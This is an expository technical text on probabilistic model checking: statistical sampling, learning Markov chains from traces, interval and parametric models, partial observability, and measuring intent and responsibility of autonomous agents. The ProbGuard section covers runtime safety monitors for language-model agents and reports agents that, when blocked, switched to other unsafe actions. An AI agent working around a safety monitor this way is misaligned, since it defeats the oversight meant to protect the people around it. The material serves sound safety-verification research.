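For a query such as "does the robot crash within 100 steps?", the simulator can stop each run at the step limit. Without a limit, it has to detect when a crash can no longer happen. This is easy if the robot has delivered and stays where it is. According to Budde and colleagues, in most verification models each run ends in a single state that it never leaves, so tools usually check only for such a state.

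A robot waiting at the junction is harder to classify. It may wait forever, or it may be the hesitant robot, which waits with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise goes slow. If the engineer knows that every possible move has a probability of at least 0.002, a robot that can leave has at least a 95% chance of doing so within 1,500 steps. The simulator can then treat a robot that is still there after 1,500 steps as stuck. But these decisions use up part of the allowed error δ, and in larger models the simulator has to store which states the run has visited, so sampling loses the low memory use that made it attractive.

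*Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) looks for a sufficient time limit by checking the property and its negation together. The robot that always goes slow and back has a 0.956 probability of having delivered after 13 steps. The probability of a later crash is therefore at most 0.044, so 13 steps are enough to compare the crash probability with a limit of 0.05.

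Some runs take very long to end. For the machine that breaks down or retires after five million steps on average, 18,445 runs would take about 92 billion steps, while interval iteration needed 69 million.

### Why the choices must be settled first

At the junction, a simulator has to take either the fast route or the slow one. If the model gives no probability for this choice, the simulator has to supply one. Brázdil and colleagues note that PRISM chooses between the options with equal probability. As the engineer samples more runs, the estimate therefore approaches 0.109, the figure given earlier for a delivery robot that chooses at random.

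Tools such as modes can instead try many randomly generated strategies and keep the best or worst. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) applies this idea to several goals at once. A model with 1,000 two-way choices has about 10³⁰¹ memoryless strategies, so a sample may include none close to the best or worst. Brázdil and colleagues point out that the result is only a lower bound on the maximum, so it can prove that a dangerous strategy exists but cannot rule one out. Trying more strategies also makes it more likely that at least one estimate is wrong by chance. To have 95% joint confidence across 100 strategies, each can use only a hundredth of δ, which raises the number of runs per strategy from 18,445 to 41,471.

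Reinforcement learning can direct the search. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues keeps an upper and a lower confidence limit for every state and action, and samples the action with the highest upper limit. It stops once the limits show whether the best achievable probability is above the threshold. Brázdil and colleagues prove that sampling can produce both upper and lower bounds on the maximum probability even without a time limit, though they present this mainly as a proof that it is possible. These methods are unnecessary when the strategy is fixed.

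### Learning a chain from traces

Statistical model checking estimates one probability for one question. An engineer can also use the recorded runs, or traces, to estimate the Markov chain itself, then give the chain to a model checker. The model checker can then compute how likely a crash is from the system's current state, so the engineer can intervene before it happens.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) does this for language-model agents and self-driving cars. It first reduces each detailed state to a list of yes-or-no facts. For a household agent that should not leave a lit stove unattended for too long, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the agent has been away longer than the limit T. These three facts give at most eight abstract states.

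The program then counts transitions between abstract states. If nᵢ transitions leave state i and nᵢⱼ of them lead to j, the frequency estimate is nᵢⱼ/nᵢ. In the stove example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions from the state where it was in the kitchen with the stove off, so the estimate is 0.168.

A transition that never appears in the traces gets an estimate of 0, which removes it from the chain. If it was the only way to an unsafe state, the model checker will report that the agent is certain to stay safe. Laplace smoothing prevents this by adding one imaginary observation of every transition that the engineer considers possible:

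P̂(i, j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here kᵢ is the number of possible next states. If a state has three possible next states and the agent leaves it 30 times without entering the unsafe one, the estimated probability of entering the unsafe state is 1/33 ≈ 0.03 instead of 0.

The learned chain is "probably approximately correct" for a property φ if

P(|P̂(φ) − P(φ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where P̂(φ) is the property's probability in the learned chain and P(φ) is its probability in the true one. "Approximately" refers to the error ε, and "probably" to the chance δ that the traces were unrepresentative.

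Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can cause large errors in the result. Suppose an engineer estimates the machine's probability of breaking down as 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per second and its probability of retiring as 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, when both are 10⁻⁷. Each estimate is off by only 5 × 10⁻⁸, but the learned probability that the machine eventually breaks down is 0.75 instead of 0.5, an error five million times larger. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues bound this growth with a "conditioning number". It was between 1 and 481 for the household agents, but between 10⁷ and 10⁸ for the cars, which stay in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of their steps.

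With smoothing, estimating to within 0.1 at 95% confidence required between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the household agents. The cars would have needed an impractical number, so their probabilities were estimated from plain frequencies, with a weaker guarantee that covers only the probability of reaching an unsafe state. That guarantee required 185 to 1,016 traces.

The lower figure matches the one the sample-size formula gives for an error of 0.1. The delivery robot shows why learning a chain can need no more runs than counting. Suppose 30 runs contain 57 visits to the junction, followed by 27 obstacles, 29 deliveries and 1 crash. The learned chain gives a crash probability of (1/57)/(1 − 27/57) = 1/30, which is the share of runs that crashed.

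Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 traces for each driving scenario or household task. They acknowledge that this is too few for the guarantee and say they were testing whether the warnings are useful. With 30 runs, a probability estimated by counting is guaranteed only to be within about 0.25 of the true value, at 95% confidence. Even this bound applies only to the probability from the start of a run, whereas the monitor needs the probability from the current state, which may have appeared in only a few of the traces.

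### Warnings, false alarms and unfinished tasks

While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability of staying safe from the current abstract state and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold. A higher threshold means earlier and more frequent warnings. In seven driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic rule, ProbGuard always warned beforehand. On safe drives from six other scenarios, the false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

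The threshold without false alarms often gave very little warning. In three of the seven scenarios the warning time was less than a second, and in one it was 0.01 seconds, which is shorter than the monitor's response time of about 0.1 seconds. The observed false-alarm rate of 0% is also uncertain. If the six scenarios count as six independent trials, the formula for runs without failures shows only that the rate is below 39% at 95% confidence. The thresholds are 0.2 apart, which is less than the error of 0.25 possible with 30 traces, so their values should not be read as accurate probabilities.

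For the household agents, driven by the older model GPT-4o-mini, ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Completed tasks per unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 1.5 |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 1.7 |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 1.9 |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 3.9 |
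| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 4.0 |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 3.4 |

A monitor that stopped agents at random would reduce both percentages in proportion, like the robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to wait forever, so the last column would stay at 1.5. It rises, which shows that the learned chains help identify dangerous runs, even with 30 traces. Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5.

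These percentages were measured on the monitored agent, so they are better evidence of its safety than the learned chain, which describes the agent without warnings. A warning is meant to change what the agent does next, but the agent may respond in an unhelpful way. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of a different system that stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation, because they switched to other unsafe actions.

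### Errors that more traces cannot remove

The guarantee compares the learned chain with a true chain over the same abstract states. Such a chain exists only if the abstract state contains everything from the past that affects the future, which is the Markov property. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover abstractions that omit relevant information.

Suppose the abstraction records only the location of the delivery robot that goes slow until its first obstacle and fast afterwards. The traces then mix first visits to the junction, where the crash probability is 0.068, with visits after an obstacle, where it is 0.1. With unlimited traces, the learned chain gives 0.068 for every visit. If the monitor is set to warn when the crash probability is above 0.08, it will never warn at the junction, even when the robot is about to take the fast route. The chain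 also gives a probability of about 0.105 that the robot meets two obstacles, although this robot never meets more than one.

More traces only bring the estimates closer to these wrong values. Adding "has met an obstacle" to the abstract state corrects the estimates, just as adding a memory variable did in the exact model. An interval MDP, which keeps a range for each transition probability, allows for having too few traces but does not add the missing fact to the state.

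The stove example has the same weakness. If the limit T is ten minutes, an agent that has been away for one minute is in the same abstract state as one that has been away for nine, so the monitor gives both the same risk. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues avoid this for traffic rules with deadlines by running a countdown alongside the chain, which makes the remaining time part of the state. The stove model would need a similar countdown.

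An engineer can test for missing history by dividing the traces. For the robot, this means comparing its choices at the junction before and after an obstacle. It always goes slow before and fast after, so a handful of traces would reveal the problem. But this works only if the engineer thinks to check for obstacles and the traces record them.

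## Uncertain transition probabilities and hidden states

The transition probabilities in a model are often only estimates. The delivery robot's table gives a slow trip a crash probability of 0.02, but the engineer may know only that this probability, c, lies between 0.01 and 0.03. For the robot that always goes slow and back, the equation for the junction becomes x = c + 0.48x, so x = c/0.52. The robot's total crash probability therefore lies between 0.019 and 0.058. The operator's limit of 0.05 falls inside this range, so the engineer can't tell whether the robot meets it.

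### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

An interval MDP can represent this kind of uncertainty. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which an action may lead to any distribution over next states that keeps each probability between a lower and an upper bound. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, such a distribution exists only if the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. Once a strategy fixes the choice of action, the model becomes an interval Markov chain, which represents all the ordinary Markov chains within the bounds.

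The highest crash probability over all these chains satisfies

x(s) = maxₚ Σₜ p(t) · x(t)

where p ranges over the distributions that the bounds allow in state s. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe a quick way to find the worst p. Every next state first receives its lower bound. The leftover probability goes to the worst next state until that state reaches its upper bound, then to the second worst, and so on. Suppose that all three outcomes of a slow trip are uncertain:

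| Next state | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (crashed) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| b (blocked) | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| d (delivered) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The lower bounds sum to 0.89, which leaves 0.11 to distribute. In the worst case, 0.02 of this goes to the crash and 0.09 to the obstacle, so the total crash probability is 0.03/0.48 = 0.0625. The best case distributes it in the reverse order and gives 0.01/0.56 ≈ 0.018. The upper bounds cannot all be used at once because they sum to 1.11.

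The model checker repeats the sorting at every step of value iteration, because which next state is worst depends on values it is still computing. If the strategy is not fixed either, the model checker also picks the action with the best worst case. With the obstacle probability again exactly 0.48, always going slow beats always going fast as long as the upper bound on c is below 0.052, because 0.052/0.52 = 0.1.

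Volk and colleagues applied this to the First Orchard game by replacing each of the die's six probabilities of 1/6 with the interval from 5/36 to 7/36. With a fair die, the best winning probability is 0.631. It falls to 0.432 if the probabilities within these intervals are the least favorable to the players, and rises to 0.796 if they are the most favorable. They conclude that a change of 1/36 in the die matters much more than the players' choices.

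The range is probably wider than any one biased die could produce. In each state, the worst die gives three sides a probability of 7/36 each and the other three 5/36 each. The favoured sides always include the raven and trees that are already empty, since rolling an empty tree wastes a turn. The worst die therefore changes as trees become empty, whereas a real die has the same bias on every roll.

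### Probabilities that vary together

The same problem can make the bounds for the robot far too wide. Suppose that a slow trip crashes with probability 0.02 and meets an obstacle with an unknown probability b between 0.38 and 0.58. The chance that the robot meets exactly one obstacle and then delivers is b(0.98 − b). If b is the same on both trips, this lies between 0.228 and 0.240. The interval method returns 0.152 to 0.348 because the automaton for this property splits the junction into two product states, one before the obstacle and one after, and the method picks a value of b for each separately. The upper bound of 0.348 uses b = 0.58 on the first trip and b = 0.38 on the second.

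Suilen and colleagues report that, for the plain probability of reaching a target under a memoryless strategy, it makes no difference whether an unknown probability stays fixed or changes from visit to visit. The robot's crash probability, for example, is highest when c = 0.03 on every visit, even if c is allowed to change. A strategy with memory splits states as an automaton does, and Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, warn that the bounds then become overly conservative.

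A parametric Markov chain avoids this by writing the unknown probabilities as expressions in shared parameters. For the robot that always goes slow and back, the crash probability is

x = c/(1 − b)

With b = 0.48, the operator's limit requires the corridor's c to be at most 0.026. Near c = 0.02 and b = 0.48, raising c by 0.001 raises x by about 0.0019, while raising b by the same amount raises x by only about 0.00007, which is 26 times less. An engineer with time for one more experiment should therefore use it to count crashes rather than obstacles.

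For the machine that breaks down with probability p per second and retires with probability q, the formula is p/(p + q). At p = q = 10⁻⁷, its slope is 2.5 million in p and minus 2.5 million in q, which is why small estimation errors had a large effect in the earlier example.

Such formulas soon become unmanageable. Volk and colleagues found that the formula for winning a simplified Orchard game is very large even with only 90 states. In *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) compute the slopes without the formula by differentiating a linear program. Their method handles models with over a million states and thousands of parameters, and can identify the most influential parameters.

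A slope describes only small changes. If the hesitant robot waits at the junction with probability w at each step, it crashes with probability 1/26 for every w below 1 and never crashes if w = 1. The slope is 0 for every w below 1, so a sensitivity analysis there would not reveal the jump at w = 1.

A program can cover a whole range of parameter values by using intervals and splitting the range wherever they are too coarse. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a run reaches its target with probability p(1 − p)q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 0.175, but intervals give 0.294 because they allow p = 0.6 in one state and p = 0.3 in the next. Proving that the probability stays below 0.2 this way takes at least six interval chains. Heck and colleagues first merge the two steps that depend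 on p into one, and then need only one interval chain. In general, checking all instances of a parametric chain is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has no real root, while checking an interval chain takes polynomial time.

### Intervals from data

The bounds usually come from counting transitions. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard method, which computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition and divides the permitted error δ equally among them. Suppose 10,000 slow trips ended in 200 crashes, 4,800 obstacles and 5,000 deliveries. With δ = 0.05 split three ways, the intervals are roughly 0.017 to 0.024 for a crash, 0.468 to 0.492 for an obstacle and 0.488 to 0.512 for a delivery. In the resulting interval chain, the total crash probability is between 0.032 and 0.046, so the robot meets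 its limit of 0.05.

This result also holds with 95% confidence, because all three intervals are correct with probability at least 0.95, and the interval chain then covers the true chain. The same 95% applies to every property and every strategy that uses these transitions, including a strategy the engineer chooses after looking at the data. For one fixed question, counting whole runs is more precise. The 10,000 trips make up 5,200 attempted deliveries, and 200 crashes in 5,200 runs give an interval from 0.033 to 0.044. The difference grows in a large model, because each of thousands of transitions gets only a tiny share of δ.

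When transition probabilities are related in a known way, data about one can narrow the estimate of another. Suppose the engineer assumes that a fast trip is exactly five times as likely to crash as a slow one. If the data put the fast trip's crash probability between 0.09 and 0.11, the slow trip's must lie between 0.018 and 0.022, even if the robot has hardly ever gone slow. Schnitzer and colleagues collect all such constraints and keep only the parameter values that satisfy every one. Sometimes no values do, as would happen here if data from the slow trips put their crash probability between 0.026 and 0.03. Estimating each interval separately would not reveal this conflict. With δ = 0.05, a correct model produces such a conflict at most 5% of the time, so it is evidence that the "five times" assumption is wrong.

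A transition that has never been observed may still be possible. If the robot meets no obstacle on 1,000 fast trips, the interval for the probability of an obstacle still runs from 0 to about 0.005. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common workaround, assuming that every transition in the real system has at least some minimum probability. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed transitions sum to more than 1 minus this minimum, the remaining probability is too small for an unobserved transition.

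The result of model checking can depend on whether a transition's probability interval includes 0. The robot that should keep delivering forever succeeds with probability 0 if each trip's crash probability lies between 0.000001 and 0.02. If the interval starts at 0, the probability of success could be 0 or 1. Bahmani and colleagues show that when no possible transition has a lower bound of 0, the automata that work for ordinary MDPs also work for interval MDPs. Otherwise the problem resembles a game against an opponent who can delete transitions, and some of those automata give wrong results.

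All these intervals describe the environment that produced the data. In their 2024 paper, Schnitzer and colleagues also bound the risk in a new environment. They tested a strategy for a simulated drone in 300 randomly drawn environments, which differed in conditions such as wind, and learned an interval MDP for each. The lowest guaranteed probability of completing the task was 0.7100, compared with a true lowest value of 0.7110. With 99% confidence, the chance that the probability is below 0.7100 in a new environment drawn in the same way is at most 2.7%.

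### Decisions without the full state

So far the robot has always known its current state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), each state produces an observation, several states may produce the same one, and a strategy can use only past observations and actions. Suppose the corridor's floor is dry or wet with equal probability, and the robot can't tell which. On the fast route, the robot crashes with probability 0.02 if the floor is dry and 0.18 if it is wet, which averages to the 0.1 in the table. On the slow route, the crash probability is the same in both cases.

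A robot that could see the floor would go fast when it is dry and slow when it is wet, and would crash with probability (0.02 + 1/26)/2 ≈ 0.029. The real robot cannot see the floor, so its best strategy is to always go slow, with a crash probability of 0.038. An ordinary model checker run on the full states would return 0.029 as the minimum, and an engineer who compared the robot's strategy with that minimum would wrongly attribute the difference to the strategy instead of the missing sensor.

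Hiding part of the state can make little difference to the best achievable result. For a variant of First Orchard in which someone secretly steals fruit before the game starts, Volk and colleagues computed a best winning probability of 0.6657 for players who know what is left on the trees and 0.6599 for players who don't. In the ordinary game, hiding the trees doesn't lower the best winning probability, because the players can keep count of the remaining fruit.

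Finding the best strategy for a POMDP is undecidable for properties without a time limit, so no algorithm can solve every case. The best action may depend on the robot's belief, which is the probability of each state given everything it has observed, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Tools therefore compute lower and upper bounds, which were tight for the Orchard variant but may be far apart for other models. Memory also matters more. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a robot on a grid that can't distinguish two of its locations. Every memoryless strategy has probability 0 of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. A strategy with memory can succeed by moving east twice, which makes one of the two locations more likely, and then turning south.

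This difficulty doesn't arise when checking a given finite-memory strategy, because the model contains the full state even though the robot doesn't observe it. A program can build the usual chain of state-memory pairs, choosing each action from the observation and memory alone, and solve the equations exactly.

### Errors of perception

A learned classifier is a source of observations that are sometimes wrong. Give the robot a camera that identifies the floor correctly with probability a, and let it go fast if the camera reports a dry floor and slow otherwise. Its crash probability is

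x ≈ 0.109 − 0.08a

With a perfect camera, the crash probability is 0.029, as before. With an accuracy of 0.9 it is 0.037, barely better than always going slow, and below about 0.885 the robot would be safer without the camera. If tests show only that the accuracy is between 0.85 and 0.95, the crash probability is between 0.033 and 0.041, so the engineer doesn't know whether the camera helps.

*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a robot that helps people with restricted mobility put on a coat. A classifier estimates whether the person is comfortable, and the robot then chooses whether to dress them slowly or quickly. The person's true state is hidden, so the dressing process is a POMDP, and the classifier's accuracy is one of its parameters, estimated from test data. The robot can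 use a fast classifier, a slower and more accurate one, or both. A controller chooses among these options according to how accurate the monitoring is, but that accuracy depends on the controller's choice, so the program has to analyse the two models together. An engineer defines the states of these "world models", and data and expert knowledge supply only the parameter values.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether errors repeat. Suppose the delivery robot takes three pictures of the floor and uses the majority result. If each picture is wrong independently with probability 0.1, the majority is right with probability 0.972, and the crash probability falls to about 0.031. If a reflection causes the error, all three pictures will probably be wrong, and the crash probability stays at 0.037. To represent this, the engineer needs to include the reflection in the model's hidden state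 and use test data that show how often the camera repeats a mistake.

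## Reachability probabilities as evidence of intent

The calculations so far help an operator decide whether to trust a robot. After a crash, an investigator may instead want to know whether the robot acted to bring it about, or was careless or unlucky. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes answering this by comparing the crash probability under the robot's own strategy with the lowest and highest crash probabilities over all strategies. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), restates the method and replies to several objections.

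Both works use "intention" narrowly, to mean the states that an agent plans towards. Some older AI programs store their goals explicitly, so an investigator can read them in the code. A neural network doesn't store its goals this way, so the method uses only the strategy's effects.

An agent that intended a crash, knew its environment perfectly and always chose the best action would achieve the maximum crash probability. Real agents fall short of this, perhaps because their training stopped early, they are balancing several goals, or their training environment differed from the real one. The method therefore measures how close a strategy comes to the maximum.

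### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

Let p(s) be the probability of a crash from state s under the robot's own strategy, and let pmin(s) and pmax(s) be the lowest and highest values over all strategies. The scope of agency, or agency for short, is the range that the robot's choices can cover:

agency(s) = pmax(s) − pmin(s)

The intention quotient is the position of the robot's own strategy within that range:

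quotient(s) = (p(s) − pmin(s)) / (pmax(s) − pmin(s))

At the junction, the agency is 0.164 − 0.0385 ≈ 0.126. The robot that tosses a coin at every visit crashes with probability 0.0789, so its quotient is (0.0789 − 0.0385)/0.126 ≈ 0.32.

| Strategy | Crash probability | Quotient at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| always slow, then back | 0.0385 | 0 |
| a coin at every visit, then back | 0.0789 | 0.32 |
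| always fast | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| always slow, then push | 0.164 | 1 |

When the agency is close to 0, the quotient is weak evidence of intent. If the probability of a crash is between 0.90 and 0.91 under every strategy, the quotient can still take any value from 0 to 1, although the robot's choices hardly change that probability.

An accident is a sequence of states, or trace, so the method averages over it. The agency of a trace is the plain average over its states. The quotient of a trace is a weighted average in which each state counts in proportion to its agency. Since agency times quotient is p − pmin, this simplifies to

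quotient(trace) = Σ (p − pmin) / Σ (pmax − pmin)

Suppose the coin-tossing robot meets an obstacle, goes back and then crashes. The agency is 0.126 at the junction, 0.262 at the obstacle, 0.126 at the junction again and 0 after the crash, which gives an average of 0.128. The quotient of the trace is 0.24, lower than the 0.32 at the junction, because the robot could have pushed at the obstacle but did not.

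The investigator also sets three thresholds. In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require an agency of at least 0.5 for any verdict. A quotient of at least 0.75 then counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of at most 0.25 as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In all other cases the evidence is insufficient. No trace in the robot's corridor can support a verdict, even for the robot that always pushes, because the agency is at most 0.262 in every state.

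### The car and the pedestrian

In the main experiment, a simulated car hits a pedestrian near a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and part of the road is slippery. The car can brake, accelerate or coast at up to 5 metres per second. The pedestrian moves at random but tends to use the crosswalk and stay out of the car's way. The model has about 120,000 states.

On the actual trace, the quotient was 0.73, but the agency was only 0.18, too low for a verdict. The product of the two, 0.13, is the average amount by which the car's strategy raised the collision probability above the lowest achievable value.

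The program then generates counterfactual traces as further evidence. These are hypothetical accidents similar to the original. The car and the pedestrian make the same movements, but the program varies the length and slipperiness of the wet stretch, the pedestrian's caution, and whether the truck blocks the view. Each new trace must be possible in the model and end in a collision. The program adds five traces at a time until it reaches a verdict or a limit.

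| Traces, including the actual one | Quotient | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 traces and about five minutes of computation, the method found evidence of intentional behaviour. The finding was correct. Cano Córdoba explains that the car was programmed to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if an opportunity arose.

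Cano Córdoba and colleagues compared this car with two others in the same accident. The three were almost impossible to tell apart from the actual trace alone, but their final quotients differed. The first car ended with a quotient of 0.86. A reckless car that ignored the pedestrian's position had a quotient of 0.53 at the limit of 100 traces, so it got no verdict. A cautious car ended at 0.14 after 26 traces, which counts as evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

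The experiment is a demonstration, not a blind test, because the researchers built the accident and the cars by hand. Cano Córdoba says a thorough validation would compare the measure with people's judgments of the same behaviour. The formula printed in both works counts a collision when the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it. Read literally, this includes a pedestrian far down the road who is level with the car's lane. The researchers presumably meant "and", but even then a near miss would count.

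### Which alternatives to compare

The quotient depends on which strategies the investigator allows in the comparison. For the robot that always goes fast, it can take almost any value:

| Strategies in the comparison | Lowest | Highest | Quotient of always fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| no robot may go back | 0.1 | 0.164 | 0 |
| all strategies in the original table | 0.0385 | 0.164 | 0.49 |
| robots may also wait forever | 0 | 0.164 | 0.61 |
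| no robot may push | 0.0385 | 0.1 | 1 |

The robot behaves identically in all four rows. Cano Córdoba and colleagues recognise the problem and exclude unrealistic strategies, such as those that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. This is sensible, because otherwise every moving car would be compared with a parked one. But someone has to choose the 15-metre threshold, and in a dispute the manufacturer and the victim would probably prefer different exclusions.

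The thresholds raise a similar problem. Cano Córdoba calls the values in the experiment "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that all parties agree on them in advance. A criminal court could set stricter thresholds than a civil court. But a quotient of 0.84 does not mean that intent is 84% likely. To connect a threshold with a standard such as "beyond reasonable doubt", researchers would need to know how often merely careless agents exceed it, and three cars are too few to estimate that. Lowering the upper threshold from 0.75 to 0.5 would put the reckless car in the same category as the one programmed to hit people.

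### Choosing the counterfactuals

Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest favouring counterfactual traces with high agency. This is sound, because a car's behaviour is weak evidence of its aims when it can barely influence the outcome. However, the verdict is then more about the car's general tendencies than about this particular collision, where its choices made little difference.

The way traces are selected could also affect the result. The researchers report sampling the surroundings uniformly, which should give every batch about the same average agency. But the averages calculated from the table are about 0.36 for the first five counterfactuals and 0.57 for the next fifteen. A preference for high-agency traces may explain the difference. If the conditions that raise agency also raise the quotient, this preference makes a finding of intent more likely. Stopping as soon as the numbers cross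 a threshold also makes that finding more likely. Fixing the number of traces and the sampling rule in advance would remove both concerns.

More traces also don't help if the possible explanations all predict the same behavior. Suppose no robot may push, so a robot that always goes fast has a quotient of 1. It might be built to crash, or just to arrive quickly. Now suppose better brakes reduce the crash probability of the fast route from 0.1 to 0.01, and the robot's inputs include information about the brakes. A robot built to crash would switch to the slow route, which now has the higher crash probability. A robot built to arrive quickly would stay on the fast route, and its quotient would fall to 0.

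That one case is enough to reject the explanation that the robot seeks crashes. But the method averages its results, and the average of 1 and 0 is 0.5, which is inconclusive. An investigator should therefore look at the individual traces as well as the average.

### Faults that look like purposes

A fault can also produce a high quotient. Suppose a programming error makes the delivery robot push whenever it should go back. It then has the highest possible crash probability and a quotient of 1, even though nobody designed it to crash and nothing in its program represents crashing as a goal.

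Cano Córdoba discusses a similar case, in which a car's camera misreads 30 speed-limit signs as 80. The car speeds up to 80 in these slow zones, so the method finds evidence that it is speeding intentionally. Inspecting its internal beliefs would show that it was trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba accepts this as an inherent limitation of the method, and so claims only to find evidence of intentional *behaviour*. The reply to the objection is that the fault is systematic and, for other road users, equivalent to deliberate speeding.

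This is a good reason to take the car off the road, but a weaker reason to treat its manufacturer like one that programmed the car to speed. It also conflicts with another of Cano Córdoba's replies, that negligence and recklessness produce middling quotients. The reckless car in the experiment did have a middling quotient, but the misread signs and the faulty robot produce high ones.

A low quotient combined with high agency seems to be stronger evidence against intent, because an agent trying to cause a crash would have to keep missing good opportunities. An incompetent agent could still miss them.

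Missing information also distorts the quotient. The earlier robot that cannot tell a dry floor from a wet one and always goes slow has a quotient of 0.13 on a dry floor instead of 0, because the comparison includes robots that can tell the difference. A fairer comparison would include only strategies that use the same observations.

Investigators usually want to know an agent's aims so they can predict what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides the agent, and derive theoretical bounds on what its behaviour reveals about its actions in new environments. Cano Córdoba and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they have the agent's whole strategy, not just a record of its actions. But the strategy covers only the states in the model. For a neural network, the incremental construction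 described earlier can give p, but computing pmin and pmax still requires the full model.

### Intent in law

Criminal law grades harm by the state of mind behind it. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), intentional harm is the most serious, followed by harm caused knowingly, then recklessly, then negligently. These legal categories depend on different facts, so the quotient should not be read as a position on this scale.

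For example, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) discusses a proposal under which an AI knows a fact if the fact is practically certain to it. This test uses the probability itself, while the quotient measures where that probability falls in the range across all strategies. The robot that always pushes has a quotient of 1, but it crashes in only 16.4% of runs. Conversely, if the crash probability ranges from 0.95 to 0.99 across all strategies, a robot at 0.96 has a quotient of 0.25 even though it will almost certainly crash.

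Negligence is defined in terms of what a reasonable actor would have done, so the relevant comparison is between the robot's crash probability and that of a reasonable robot. If a reasonable robot goes slow and back, the coin-tossing robot's crash probability is about 0.04 higher. The model checker can compute this difference once somebody has decided which strategy is reasonable.

It is also unclear whose state of mind matters. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks what "intent" could mean for a model, and whether a court should examine the model or the person who left the decision to it. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) argue that courts cannot replay a human's thoughts, so they infer purpose from whether the facts are consistent with purposeful behaviour, and that an investigator can do the same for a program. The result helps to assess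 the responsibility of whoever controls the program. Judson and colleagues leave open how the law should combine a program's apparent intent with its controller's intent.

### Responsibility without intent

Other researchers leave intent out and ask who could have prevented the harm. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, distinguish two kinds of responsibility for an outcome that has already happened. A player is causally responsible if they could have avoided the outcome by changing only their own strategy. Strategic responsibility also requires that the player knew enough to do so. Suppose two people secretly choose heads or tails, and the bad outcome is that their choices differ. Each is causally responsible, because switching would have made the choices match, but neither is strategically responsible, because neither knew the other's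 choice.

Baier and colleagues also define forward responsibility, which covers all possible runs and requires a strategy that rules out the bad outcome. This definition is too strict for the delivery robot. In the original corridor, every strategy has some chance of a crash, so the robot would not be responsible for crashes however it drove.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use probabilities instead. The total responsibility they divide among the agents is the probability of the harm under the agents' strategies minus the lowest probability the agents could have achieved together. For a single agent, this is p − pmin, the numerator of the intention quotient.

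In their example, two cars approach a junction in snow, and neither brakes. If car 1 had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2. For car 2 this probability is 0.6. They collide only if neither stops, so the collision probability is 1, compared with 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both brake. Mu and Najib divide the difference of 0.88 with the Shapley value, which averages each car's contribution over the possible orders:

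- If car 1 gives up braking first, the risk rises from 0.12 to 0.6, and car 2 then raises it to 1. Car 1 adds 0.48 and car 2 adds 0.4.
- If car 2 gives up braking first, the risk rises from 0.12 to 0.2, and car 1 then raises it to 1. Car 2 adds 0.08 and car 1 adds 0.8.

The averages are 0.64 for car 1 and 0.24 for car 2. Car 1 bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping.

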